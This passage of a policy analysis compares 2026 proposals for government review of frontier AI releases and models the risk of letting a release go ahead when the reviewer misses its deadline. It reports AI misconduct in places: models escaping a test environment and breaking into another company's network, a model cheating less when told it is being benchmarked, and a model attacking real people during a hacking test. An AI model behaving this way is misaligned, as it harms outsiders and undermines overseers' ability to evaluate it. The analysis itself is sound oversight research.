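The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Under this option, a developer could be punished if its evaluator ran out of time, while in OpenAI's plan a developer could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time. The difference makes some sense because a developer can't control how many people CAISI employs, but it can control how early it gives a hired evaluator access.

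Anthropic also wanted to avoid "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". One of its suggested safeguards would make the agency go to court for any remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency might be able to block a model provisionally, but the block would end after a set period unless a court upheld it, so the developer could go ahead if the court was slow to rule.

Another safeguard would let the agency act only on the four listed violations, not on its own view of how risky a model is. Legislators could combine the penalties and safeguards in different ways. If they chose the court option, the agency would be in much the same position as the US merger agencies. The developer could keep selling the model while the agency prepared its case, unless the agency obtained a provisional block.

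Anthropic also wants Congress to leave state AI laws in force unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the toughest measures in the framework. Even then, Anthropic wants the federal law to override state rules only on the matters it covers, such as testing for catastrophic risks.

### The FRONTIER Act's expiring bans

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give the government power to stop a model.

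The bill would require a developer to publish a report on a new model's risks "before, or concurrently with" its release, so there is no waiting period. The largest developers would also have to hire a private verification company, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety practices at least every six months.

This requirement starts no earlier than a year after the department first licenses a verifier that can take on the work. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the bill sets no consequence for missing that date and no deadline for deciding on a verifier's application. If the department never licensed a verifier, the developers would never have to be assessed.

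The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem.

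Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on March 1. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of that request. The order expires after 45 days, on April 15, or a week after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. To keep the model blocked, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, and can't do so while the developer's request is undecided. If the department misses that deadline, the block ends, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

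A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, but must make a new finding each time, based on the current facts.

Under the bill, the review clock runs after a ban instead of before a release. A model is available by default, and the government must act to ban it and keep acting to maintain the ban. This protects developers from an official who imposes a ban and then forgets about it. It protects the public less if the department is overloaded, because a dangerous model could become available again if nobody finishes the paperwork. Under the FDA's rule, by contrast, a held drug trial stays closed until the agency lifts the hold.

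A developer can ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The bill doesn't provide for a late answer, so the order would presumably stay in force until its normal end. Judges also couldn't review a provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose up to 45 days of sales without a court hearing.

It is unclear whether the act would have prevented the June 12 directive. The act would be the only legal route for restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and violations would cost up to $10 million a day. But the Commerce Department had cited a security concern that turned out to be a narrow jailbreak. If a future Secretary described a problem as less than an imminent catastrophe, they might still be able to use export controls.

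### The Senate talks and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report summarized in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters cited two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would give developers a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let them challenge a blocking decision in federal court, and override state AI laws.

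The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the sponsor of the SANDBOX Act. They hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. As of mid-September the negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear whether a developer would have to wait for the tests or what would happen if the tests were late. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said in September that he might hold one.

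A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to set up a mandatory testing program for advanced AI within 90 days of enactment, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Companies that didn't comply would owe at least $1 million a day. The 90-day deadline applies to creating the program, not to reviewing a model. The latest action Legisletter lists is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025.

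### The plans side by side

The table covers the order and the four plans whose terms are clearest.

| Plan | Wait before release | Who reviews | Who can block | If the reviewer doesn't answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2 order | Voluntary; up to 30 days of government access before release to trusted partners | NSA and other agencies | Nobody, under the order | Developer can release |
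| OpenAI's blueprint | Until CAISI finishes or its deadline passes; no length given | CAISI | Nobody | Developer can release without penalty |
| Warner's bill | 21 days | NSA | Nobody, if the developer gave access in time | Developer can release after 21 days |
| Anthropic's June framework | None | Independent evaluators | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | Developer can release, but a missing evaluation may count as a violation |
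| FRONTIER Act | None | Licensed private verifiers | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Model stays available; a ban ends unless the Secretary acts in time |

None of the five plans requires government approval before release. Two would let somebody block a model but set no waiting period, so the government might first have to act after millions of people had started using it. The other three would show the government a model before release, but wouldn't themselves give it legal power to stop the release. A merger agency, by contrast, has both a waiting period and a way to block the deal.

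The plans also differ on who should review models. The NSA knows the most about hacking and can use classified information, but the public would see little of its work. OpenAI prefers CAISI, a civilian body that it wants Congress to expand. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, which could grow faster than a government office but would depend on fees from developers. None of these reviewers yet has a long record of deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release, so it is hard to judge whether 14, 21, 30 or 90 days would be enough.

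### Which expansions would count

A review window that applied only to launches would miss many expansion decisions, such as removing a safeguard from a model already on sale.

Warner's 21-day window applies when a company "introduces" a frontier model into commerce. The bill has no separate rule for changing a model already on sale, although the NSA might argue that a heavily modified version was a new model. The June order has the same limitation because its window depends on a planned release to trusted partners.

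The other plans cover at least some changes. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation but doesn't propose any. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report for a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include adding a feature and releasing the model's weights. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria. Anthropic's framework would require a new report if a developer released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one of similar ability. Of all the plans' rules, this one is closest to the FDA's categories for changes to approved drugs, but it requires only a report, with no waiting period.

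A developer can also expand its own use of a model before any release. The senators' letter describes a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network. A review window that ended with a public launch would not have prevented this, because it happened while the models were still being tested. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model's internal use or its development, and would require large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from that use, normally every three months.

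## How much risk would silent approval add to a decision to expand AI deployment?

Most of the 2026 plans let a developer release a model if the reviewer is late. The added risk depends on how dangerous the late cases are, how good the missing review would have been, and what people lose by waiting for it. Nobody has measured these factors for frontier models, but a small calculation can show which matter most and at what values the conclusion changes. All its dollar amounts and probabilities are illustrative.

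### The calculation

Suppose a developer wants to let its chatbot run code unattended. It files a plan, and a review clock starts. The calculation needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the expansion is seriously harmful
- *H*, the harm in dollars if it is
- *c*, the chance that the reviewer finishes before the deadline
- *d*, the chance that a finished review catches a harmful expansion and stops it
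- *k*, the daily value of a harmless expansion, beyond what the version already on sale provides
- *T*, the extra days the developer waits after a missed deadline if silence blocks

If the reviewer finishes in time, the default never matters. If not, a silence-means-consent rule lets the expansion go ahead, and society suffers the harm that the review would have caught. The expected cost is *pdH*. (Harm that the review would have missed happens under either rule, so it drops out.) Under affirmative approval, the developer waits for the reviewer to finish, and if the expansion was harmless, the wait wastes *k* a day. That costs an expected (1 − *p*)*kT*. Silent approval is therefore the worse default when

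*pdH* > (1 − *p*)*kT*

Suppose one expansion in a hundred would cause $50 billion in harm, and a finished review catches 60 percent of harmful cases. Suppose also that a harmless expansion is worth $10 million a day, and a late reviewer needs 30 more days. Silent approval then has an expected cost of $300 million, about the same as the $297 million expected cost of waiting.

The tie disappears as soon as the harm changes. The table keeps everything else the same.

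| Harm if the expansion goes wrong | Expected cost of silent approval | Longest extra wait worth accepting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $6 million | 15 hours |
| $5 billion | $30 million | 3 days |
| $50 billion | $300 million | 30 days |
| $500 billion | $3 billion | 303 days |

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk sets a damage threshold of one billion dollars. On these numbers, a 1 percent chance of that much damage wouldn't justify even a day's delay, but a 10 percent chance would justify almost a week.

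The length of the wait matters just as much. With a harm of $50 billion, waiting seven more days for a late review costs $69 million, and silent approval costs more than four times as much. If the review needs another 90 days, waiting costs $891 million and silent approval is clearly better.

Reasonable people could put *H* anywhere from $5 billion to $500 billion, and *p* anywhere from one in a thousand to one in ten. They are unlikely to disagree nearly as much about the value of a month's sales. So people who disagree about the right default for AI may mostly be disagreeing about how bad the worst outcomes are and how likely they are, and a rule about deadlines can't settle that disagreement.

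### Does a shortage of reviewers decide it?

Both costs arise only when the reviewer is late, so both are multiplied by the chance of lateness, 1 − *c*, which cancels when they are compared. If the reviewer finishes on time nine times out of ten, silent approval costs an average of $30 million per filing and waiting costs $29.7 million. If she finishes on time four times out of ten, the averages are $180 million and $178 million. A staff shortage that causes this drop makes the gap between the two defaults six times as large, but doesn't change which one costs less.

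CAISI being overloaded doesn't by itself show that silence should block a release. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raised a common objection to OpenAI's missed-deadline proposal in a June 2026 reading of the company's blueprint. Khan argued that automatic permission "inverts the usual precautionary logic", because the rule restricts releases least when CAISI is most overloaded. That is true, but if silence blocked releases, an overloaded CAISI would also hold up more harmless ones.

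The cancellation is exact only if the other quantities stay the same when staff are short, and they probably don't. An agency with too few reviewers also takes longer to finish its late cases, as the EPA does with new chemicals. That makes *T* larger and favors silent approval.

On the other hand, late cases are probably riskier than average, since a reviewer can clear a simple filing quickly. Suppose 1 percent of all expansions are harmful but 3 percent of the late ones are. Silent approval then costs $900 million per late case, and waiting costs $291 million. The value of *p* should therefore be the rate for filings still under review at the deadline, which is also the rate a regulator knows least about.

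The cost of silent approval also depends on the reviewer's legal power. If CAISI had no veto, as in OpenAI's plan, and developers acted on half of its warnings, *d* would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and the cost from $300 million to $150 million.

### What does no objection tell anyone?

When a review period ends in silence, a developer can truthfully announce that the government raised no objection. Customers might take that as a sign of safety. How strong a sign it is depends heavily on *c*.

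Suppose that 100 of 1,000 expansions are harmful and that the reviewer never objects to a harmless one. If she finishes 40 percent of her reviews in time, she reviews 40 of the harmful expansions and catches 24. The other 76 go ahead, along with the 900 harmless ones. The chance that an expansion is harmful, given that nobody objected, is therefore 76 in 976, or about 7.8 percent, compared with 10 percent before the review.

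If she finishes every review, she catches 60 and misses 40. The chance of harm after no objection is then 40 in 940, or about 4.3 percent.

Of the 976 expansions that draw no objection, 600 have an unfinished review and still carry a 10 percent chance of harm. The other 376 have a finished review and a 4.3 percent chance. The 7.8 percent figure is an average across the two groups and doesn't describe the risk in either. Neither 7.8 nor 4.3 percent means that an expansion is safe, but 4.3 percent is a real improvement on 10 percent, and 7.8 percent isn't much of one. An outsider who knew whether a model's review was finished would learn far more than one who knew only that the deadline had passed.

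At present, outsiders often couldn't find out. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. However, NIST lists one for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month.

### How much can CAISI review?

CAISI has about $15 million for fiscal 2026, according to the think tank IFP. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the budget would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computers or managers.

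Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. It adds that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have passed on its findings privately, so the omission is weak evidence about the quality of its work. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

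The trade publication Executive Gov reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models. The office dates from 2023 and got its present name and mission in June 2025. It has averaged between one and four evaluations a month, depending on which date the count starts from. Evaluations can be narrow or broad, so the total doesn't measure how many full reviews CAISI could finish within a deadline.

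Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what a model is able to do, but they learn less about how well the released version would resist misuse. This is close to the right test for a decision to remove a safeguard, but a decision to add users also depends on how well the safeguards work.

Several proposals would give CAISI more money:

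| Source of the figure | Annual amount | What it would pay for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House bill described by Transformer | $20 million | Roughly the current work, slightly expanded |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing of frontier systems and assessments of Chinese models |
| IFP, fully equipped version | $84 million | Everything the administration's AI plan asks of CAISI |

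FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged version would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up.

Most of the money would go to staff. IFP budgets computing at only 8 percent of personnel and overhead costs, and Khan also thinks CAISI's main difficulty would be hiring experts whom AI companies pay much more. A sudden budget increase might therefore take a year or two to raise *c*, while a statutory deadline would apply from the date Congress set.

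### How long does an evaluation take?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is known for measuring their time horizons on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff produce one of these measurements.

METR first gets access to the model, which takes extra work if it isn't public, and adjusts the software that lets the model use tools. It then runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to check whether the model cheated. METR warns that it lacks the capacity to measure every notable release, and in August its page still listed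 Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured.

That is one measurement of one kind of ability. A review before an expansion decision would probably also cover biological weapons, hacking and the strength of the safeguards, though separate teams could assess those at the same time.

One or two weeks fits easily into any of the review windows in the 2026 plans, as long as models arrive one at a time. But suppose three developers file on the same day and a single team needs two weeks for each model. With a 21-day window, as in Warner's bill, the team finishes one review in time. With 30 days it finishes two, and with 90 days it finishes all three. With the same staff working at the same speed, *c* would be one-third, two-thirds or one, depending on the window.

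Model releases come in clusters. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the same month as GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*). It trained all three with similar methods, so a reviewer might be able to reuse some of her work. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

AI models also keep improving while reviewers work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons, the length of the longest tasks leading models can handle, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by about a fifth in 30 days and by three-quarters in 90. A model that waits three months for a late review may no longer be exceptional when it comes out. The developer loses much of the product's useful life, and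 the wait protects the public less if a rival has meanwhile released an equally capable model.

AI could in principle speed up the reviews too. METR already uses language models to flag runs in which the tested model may have cheated. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. For now, experienced people have to decide what to test.

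### Would a finished review catch the harm?

The value of 0.6 for *d* is a guess, and there are good reasons to fear that the true figure is lower.

Part of the problem is that tests become less reliable as models improve. In May 2026 METR warned that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its test suite had too few long tasks. METR has since added longer ones. Cotra, who works there, gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a regulator had to act when a model's time horizon exceeded, say, 24 hours, it couldn't have told from this result whether the model was above that threshold.

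*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore a reasonable guide to how many reviewers to hire, but a single model's score is a poor basis for a legal threshold.

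More access doesn't always give reviewers a clear answer. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusions.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change the result, and studies of whether it does have found mixed results.

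In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that was easy to cheat on. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent after peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 percent to 53. The result comes from a single environment and the author calls it very tentative, but a reviewer who relied on a test labeled this way would badly underestimate how often the newer model cheats.

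Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite bias at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, which suggests that a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

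An incident in July suggests that reviewers shouldn't discount alarming results too quickly. During one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to believe nothing is real.

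Hidden misbehavior lowers *d* in the calculation. If *d* fell from 0.6 to 0.3, a 30-day wait would be worth accepting only for harms above $99 billion, twice the earlier figure. A finished review would also give less assurance. In the example with 1,000 expansions, a reviewer who finished every case but caught only 30 percent of the harmful ones would leave a 7.2 percent chance of harm, only slightly below the 7.8 percent after silence from a good reviewer who was usually late. The calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms, which can keep a harmless expansion off the market for much longer than *T*.

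### Can anyone undo the expansion?

So far *H* has been a fixed loss that occurs as soon as an expansion goes wrong. That assumption is often too pessimistic for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can switch off a new ability, and NIST's agreements with developers provide for assessments after release, so a reviewer who misses the deadline can keep working.

Suppose the $50 billion of harm would build up evenly over a year, and the late review would lead the developer to withdraw the expansion after 30 days. Only about $4 billion of the harm would then occur, and the expected cost of silent approval would fall to about $25 million, far below the $297 million for waiting.

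If the expansion is the release of the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the full $50 billion still counts and the two defaults are nearly equal again. Khan points out that the developer also can't observe what people do with a model once its weights are out, which makes incident reports an unreliable safeguard. Reviewers who finish late can still warn people about the model, but they can't stop anyone from using it.

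In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the development of natural land to argue that when a choice can't be undone and better information is coming, waiting has value even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The calculation above includes the information from the late review, but not what else people might learn in the meantime, such as a new test or trouble with a similar model elsewhere. It therefore understates the case for waiting before releasing a model's weights.

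A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but that doesn't reverse every harm. Someone who has used the model to steal a database or design a pathogen keeps the result, and the worst harm might all happen in one day. Withdrawal also depends on somebody noticing the problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

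Expanding in small stages helps because the developer learns from each one. Small size alone may not change the comparison, since opening a new ability to 1 percent of users may cut both the possible harm and the daily value to a hundredth. But if the first stage exposes half of the harmful expansions, the chance of harm at the next stage falls from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. Silent approval of that stage then costs about $150 million, while a 30-day wait still costs almost $300 million. Staging works for harms that show up early and grow with the number of users, but it works badly for a harm that takes only one malicious user, who may not be in the first group.

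### Filing when the reviewer is busy

The calculation also assumes that reviews run late by chance, but a developer with a weak filing could submit it at a busy time, as a drug company might if silence counted as approval. If a reviewer finishes 80 percent of her cases in a quiet month and 40 percent in a busy one, and *d* is 0.6, a harmful expansion gets through without an objection 52 percent of the time in the quiet month and 76 percent in the busy one. A developer with a harmless expansion gains nothing by filing in the busy month, because the expansion would pass in either month.

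The riskier filings would therefore tend to be the ones the reviewer is least likely to finish by the deadline, so *p* would be higher for late cases than the average for all filings. Under affirmative approval, developers would instead have an incentive to avoid a busy reviewer, because the delay would only make them wait longer.

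## Who would gain power from a silence-means-consent clock, and how could one be designed?

A developer that can choose when to file has some control over how closely a regulator will read the filing. Silence-means-consent rules also shift power by determining who must act to get what they want and who can wait.

### Developers, reviewers and the White House

Developers would gain the most power. A developer that files on March 1 under a 45-day clock could rent computers, sign up customers and plan a launch for April 16 before anyone in the government has opened the file. The deadline would also help it negotiate. A reviewer who wants a stronger filter on questions about pathogens must get it by April 15 or formally object. The developer could offer her two more weeks in return for a narrower request for documents, much as merging companies do.

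The regulator could still object, but it could no longer hold a model back without giving a reason. It would also escape some responsibility. When an official approves a model that later causes harm, her name is on the approval, but after a silent approval she can blame the deadline. An official who has doubts but no proof may therefore be content to let the time run out.

A deadline might take less power from the White House than it appears to. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) argues that the government backs its "voluntary" review with the threat of immediate export controls. A deadline for CAISI would leave that threat in place. If the Commerce Department can still switch a model off the day after launch, with the power it used on Fable 5, the developer has a launch date but little certainty that the model will stay available. Only Congress could provide that certainty,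 by limiting the government's other powers as well.

### Congress and the reviewer's budget

Legislators would gain a quiet way to deregulate, because they could let more models through by cutting the reviewer's staff, without voting to exempt any of them. Suppose CAISI receives 40 filings a year and can finish 30 reviews on time, so ten models go ahead with an unfinished review. If Congress cuts CAISI's staff by a third, it finishes 20 reviews and the number of models going ahead with an unfinished one doubles to 20. Under affirmative approval, the same cut would leave those 20 models waiting, and their developers would complain to their senators within weeks.

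The default therefore affects who lobbies for the reviewer to be well funded. Companies that need an answer want an agency with enough staff to give one, which is probably part of why drug makers accept the FDA's user fees. Staffing matters less to companies that can proceed without an answer, and one with a weak filing may prefer a small agency. OpenAI asks Congress to fund CAISI properly, but it is asking before the rule exists. Khan notes that the House draft from early June implied roughly $100 million a year for CAISI.

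State legislatures would probably lose power. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a federal framework is in place. Khan warns that if Congress does this before CAISI has working test methods, laws such as California's SB 53, already in force, would stop applying before anything replaced them. If silence counted as approval, developers could release models on schedule during that gap.

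### Rivals, outside evaluators and the public

During a waiting period, an outsider's warning can still change the outcome. If approval requires an explicit decision, outsiders can warn the regulator until it decides, but if silence means consent, they have only until a fixed date, which they may not know. An overloaded regulator may also not read their warning by then.

If CAISI is late, an outside evaluator's findings may be the only ones available. OpenAI's pre-release rule would let developers share models with outside evaluators but wouldn't require them to. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month. These auditors could partly make up for a late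 CAISI review if they are allowed to send their findings to the regulator. But Khan argued in June that there was no meaningful pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI.

Rivals that file protests may know about a real flaw, or they may just want to slow a competitor down. California's rule that any timely protest prevents automatic approval would work badly here, because each of the roughly five frontier developers could stall the others. Congress could instead let a protest extend the deadline once, if it included a test result that reviewers could reproduce.

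The general public may not use its chance to comment. According to a report on EU Monitor, only Slovenia and the United Kingdom received any responses during the reporting period to public consultations under an EU directive on genetically modified microbes. Ireland's authority got a letter from one person asking about the risks of work on modified hepatitis strains. Frontier AI would surely attract more interest, but most of the comments would probably come from organized groups.

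### The case for silent approval

The best argument for silent approval is that it limits abuse by officials. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of abuse that could happen in secret under the present arrangement. The administration could approve the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner with early access to a model before an election. Or the president could hold back one company's model while releasing one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

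The think tank accepts that the June action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But the administration was already in court trying to label the company a supply-chain risk, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the action was a security measure or retaliation.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a maximum review period with release as the default when it expires. To keep restricting a model after that, the government would have to invoke a defined legal power and state its basis. Every review would end in one of five outcomes:

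- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- a restriction under a named legal authority

Each outcome would need written reasons tied to published standards. An official who wanted to punish a company could still invent a reason, but she would have to write it down, and the company could appeal to another government authority.

Open-ended waits also hurt small firms more than large ones. A big developer can keep selling its old model while the new one is under review, but a startup about to launch its first frontier model may have nothing else to sell. If the startup has no revenue and spends $20 million a month, a review that runs three months late costs it $60 million.

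Critics can reply that silent approval prevents selective delay but still lets officials help a friendly company by leaving its filing unread until the deadline passes, while they send its rival a long objection. This favoritism may be harder to prove than selective delay, because nobody has to sign the approval. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to hold all models of equivalent ability to the same standards. To prevent such favoritism, that rule would have to cover reviews the agency never finished as well as its objections.

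Khan argues that a mandatory evaluation works like a tollbooth for startups trying to reach the frontier. A review deadline doesn't help a company that can't afford the evaluation. Whether OpenAI's plan protects startups depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for compliance, and the plan doesn't specify either.

Much of the argument about abuse also supports a milder remedy: the agency must meet a public deadline and give reasons, and it can be sued to force a decision while the expansion stays on hold. Supporters of silent approval can answer that a lawsuit takes months and that the EPA has missed most of its chemical deadlines with little consequence. Their answer is strongest for expansions that a developer can reverse, because allowing those puts the public at less risk.

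### The case against

Khan mainly objects that review would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. CAISI would have no veto in OpenAI's plan, so what mainly holds a developer back is having to wait for its findings, and a missed deadline would end that wait. The developer would still be liable for severe harm, but Khan points out that liability doesn't undo a biological attack.

Developers can also cause the overload without coordinating, because none of them wants to launch a month after its rivals.

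Supporters can reply that a busy reviewer with a veto would hold up harmless models too, which is consistent with the calculation in the previous section. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it hard to object to a mandatory evaluation that has a time limit and doesn't by itself block a release. He expects that if the results were alarming enough, security officials would act with or without specific authority, and the major labs would cooperate. He also quotes Dean Ball, who thinks mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is the way to keep evaluation from becoming a licensing system.

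Mowshowitz's argument works only if CAISI has results, because an unfinished evaluation can't alarm anyone. And if officials step in without specific authority, developers are again subject to the kind of improvised power that the Center for American Progress objects to. Mowshowitz himself worries that the government might enforce a federal AI law selectively, or not at all.

Supporters of silent approval worry about officials who refuse to make decisions they could make, while critics worry about officials who want to decide but are unable to. Outsiders can't tell which kind of official is behind a delay, so a well-designed rule would need to limit the damage from both.

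### Which steps should silence permit?

EU law already sorts one risky technology in this way. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) divides laboratory and industrial work with genetically modified microbes into four classes.

| Class of work | When it may start | If the authority doesn't answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: no or negligible risk | At once, after a first notice for the premises | Work may start |
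| 2: low risk | 45 days after notice, or at once if the premises already meet the requirements for class 2 or higher | Work may start |
| 3 and 4: moderate and high risk | After written consent, due within 45 days for premises already cleared for that class and 90 days for others | Work may not start |

The organization doing the work chooses the class. If there is doubt, it must use the stricter protective measures unless the authority agrees that the evidence supports weaker ones. The authority can ask the organization to change the class and can stop the work in the meantime. The directive applies only while the microbes are contained, and putting them on the market requires separate consent.

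A model is contained, in a loose sense, while it runs only on its developer's own servers, but not once its weights are published. A similar AI law could therefore treat silence as consent for a small test or a new feature that the developer can switch off, but require explicit consent for releasing weights. The classes would be harder to define than the directive's, which are each matched to a containment level, because, as Khan notes, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development) have no agreed measurement. The shorter waits for experienced premises would also favor established AI companies if Congress copied them.

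### Extensions and pauses

Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. The EPA's rules for new chemicals, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), include a version of this. The agency can extend a review for good cause, by up to 90 days in total. It must tell the company how long the extension is and why, and publish the reasons in the Federal Register. The company can challenge the extension in court.

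An extension only postpones the choice of a default, because the extra time can run out too. Its main advantage is that the agency has to admit publicly that it is late. An official stalling for political reasons would find that uncomfortable, while an overloaded one would get more time and perhaps some sympathy from Congress.

The rules on stopping the clock also need limits. Under the microbe directive, the days an authority spends waiting for information or holding a public consultation don't count. The directive doesn't cap the number of information requests, so an authority could stretch 45 days over many months. For AI, Congress could let reviewers stop the clock with one request, made in the first ten days, and ask any later questions while the clock runs. Days when the developer hasn't provided working access to the model shouldn't count either. That would close the loophole OpenAI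 left when it excused delays from "other constraints".

Developers may also want a pause, for instance to fix a flaw the reviewers found. Under the chemical rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the EPA can grant a pause of up to 15 days on an oral request, and a company that wants longer must ask in writing. An AI law should probably make all such pauses public, since agreed delays can hurt people who never agreed to them, as they did on the Klamath River.

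### What should the public see?

De Mooy argues that the government should classify specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She wants annual figures on how many models were reviewed and how long the reviews took, and a public log of extensions. She also complains that about 100 organizations had early access to models under unpublished selection criteria.

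The microbe directive lists facts that a company can't keep confidential, including its name, the place of use, the class of work, the containment measures and the expected harmful effects. A similar list for AI could cover the developer, the type of expansion, the safeguards and the date on which silence would count as permission. French authorities already publish such a date for some permits.

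After the deadline, the regulator should publish a second notice listing the tests it finished. A customer could then tell a model that passed its tests from one that nobody had tested. The notice would also make favoritism easier to spot, because anyone could count each applicant's unfinished reviews.

### Recall after the deadline

How easily a regulator can withdraw permission matters as much as the default. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let a judge halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained this would make a dangerous model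 harder to stop, and that the company said it would revise the bill.

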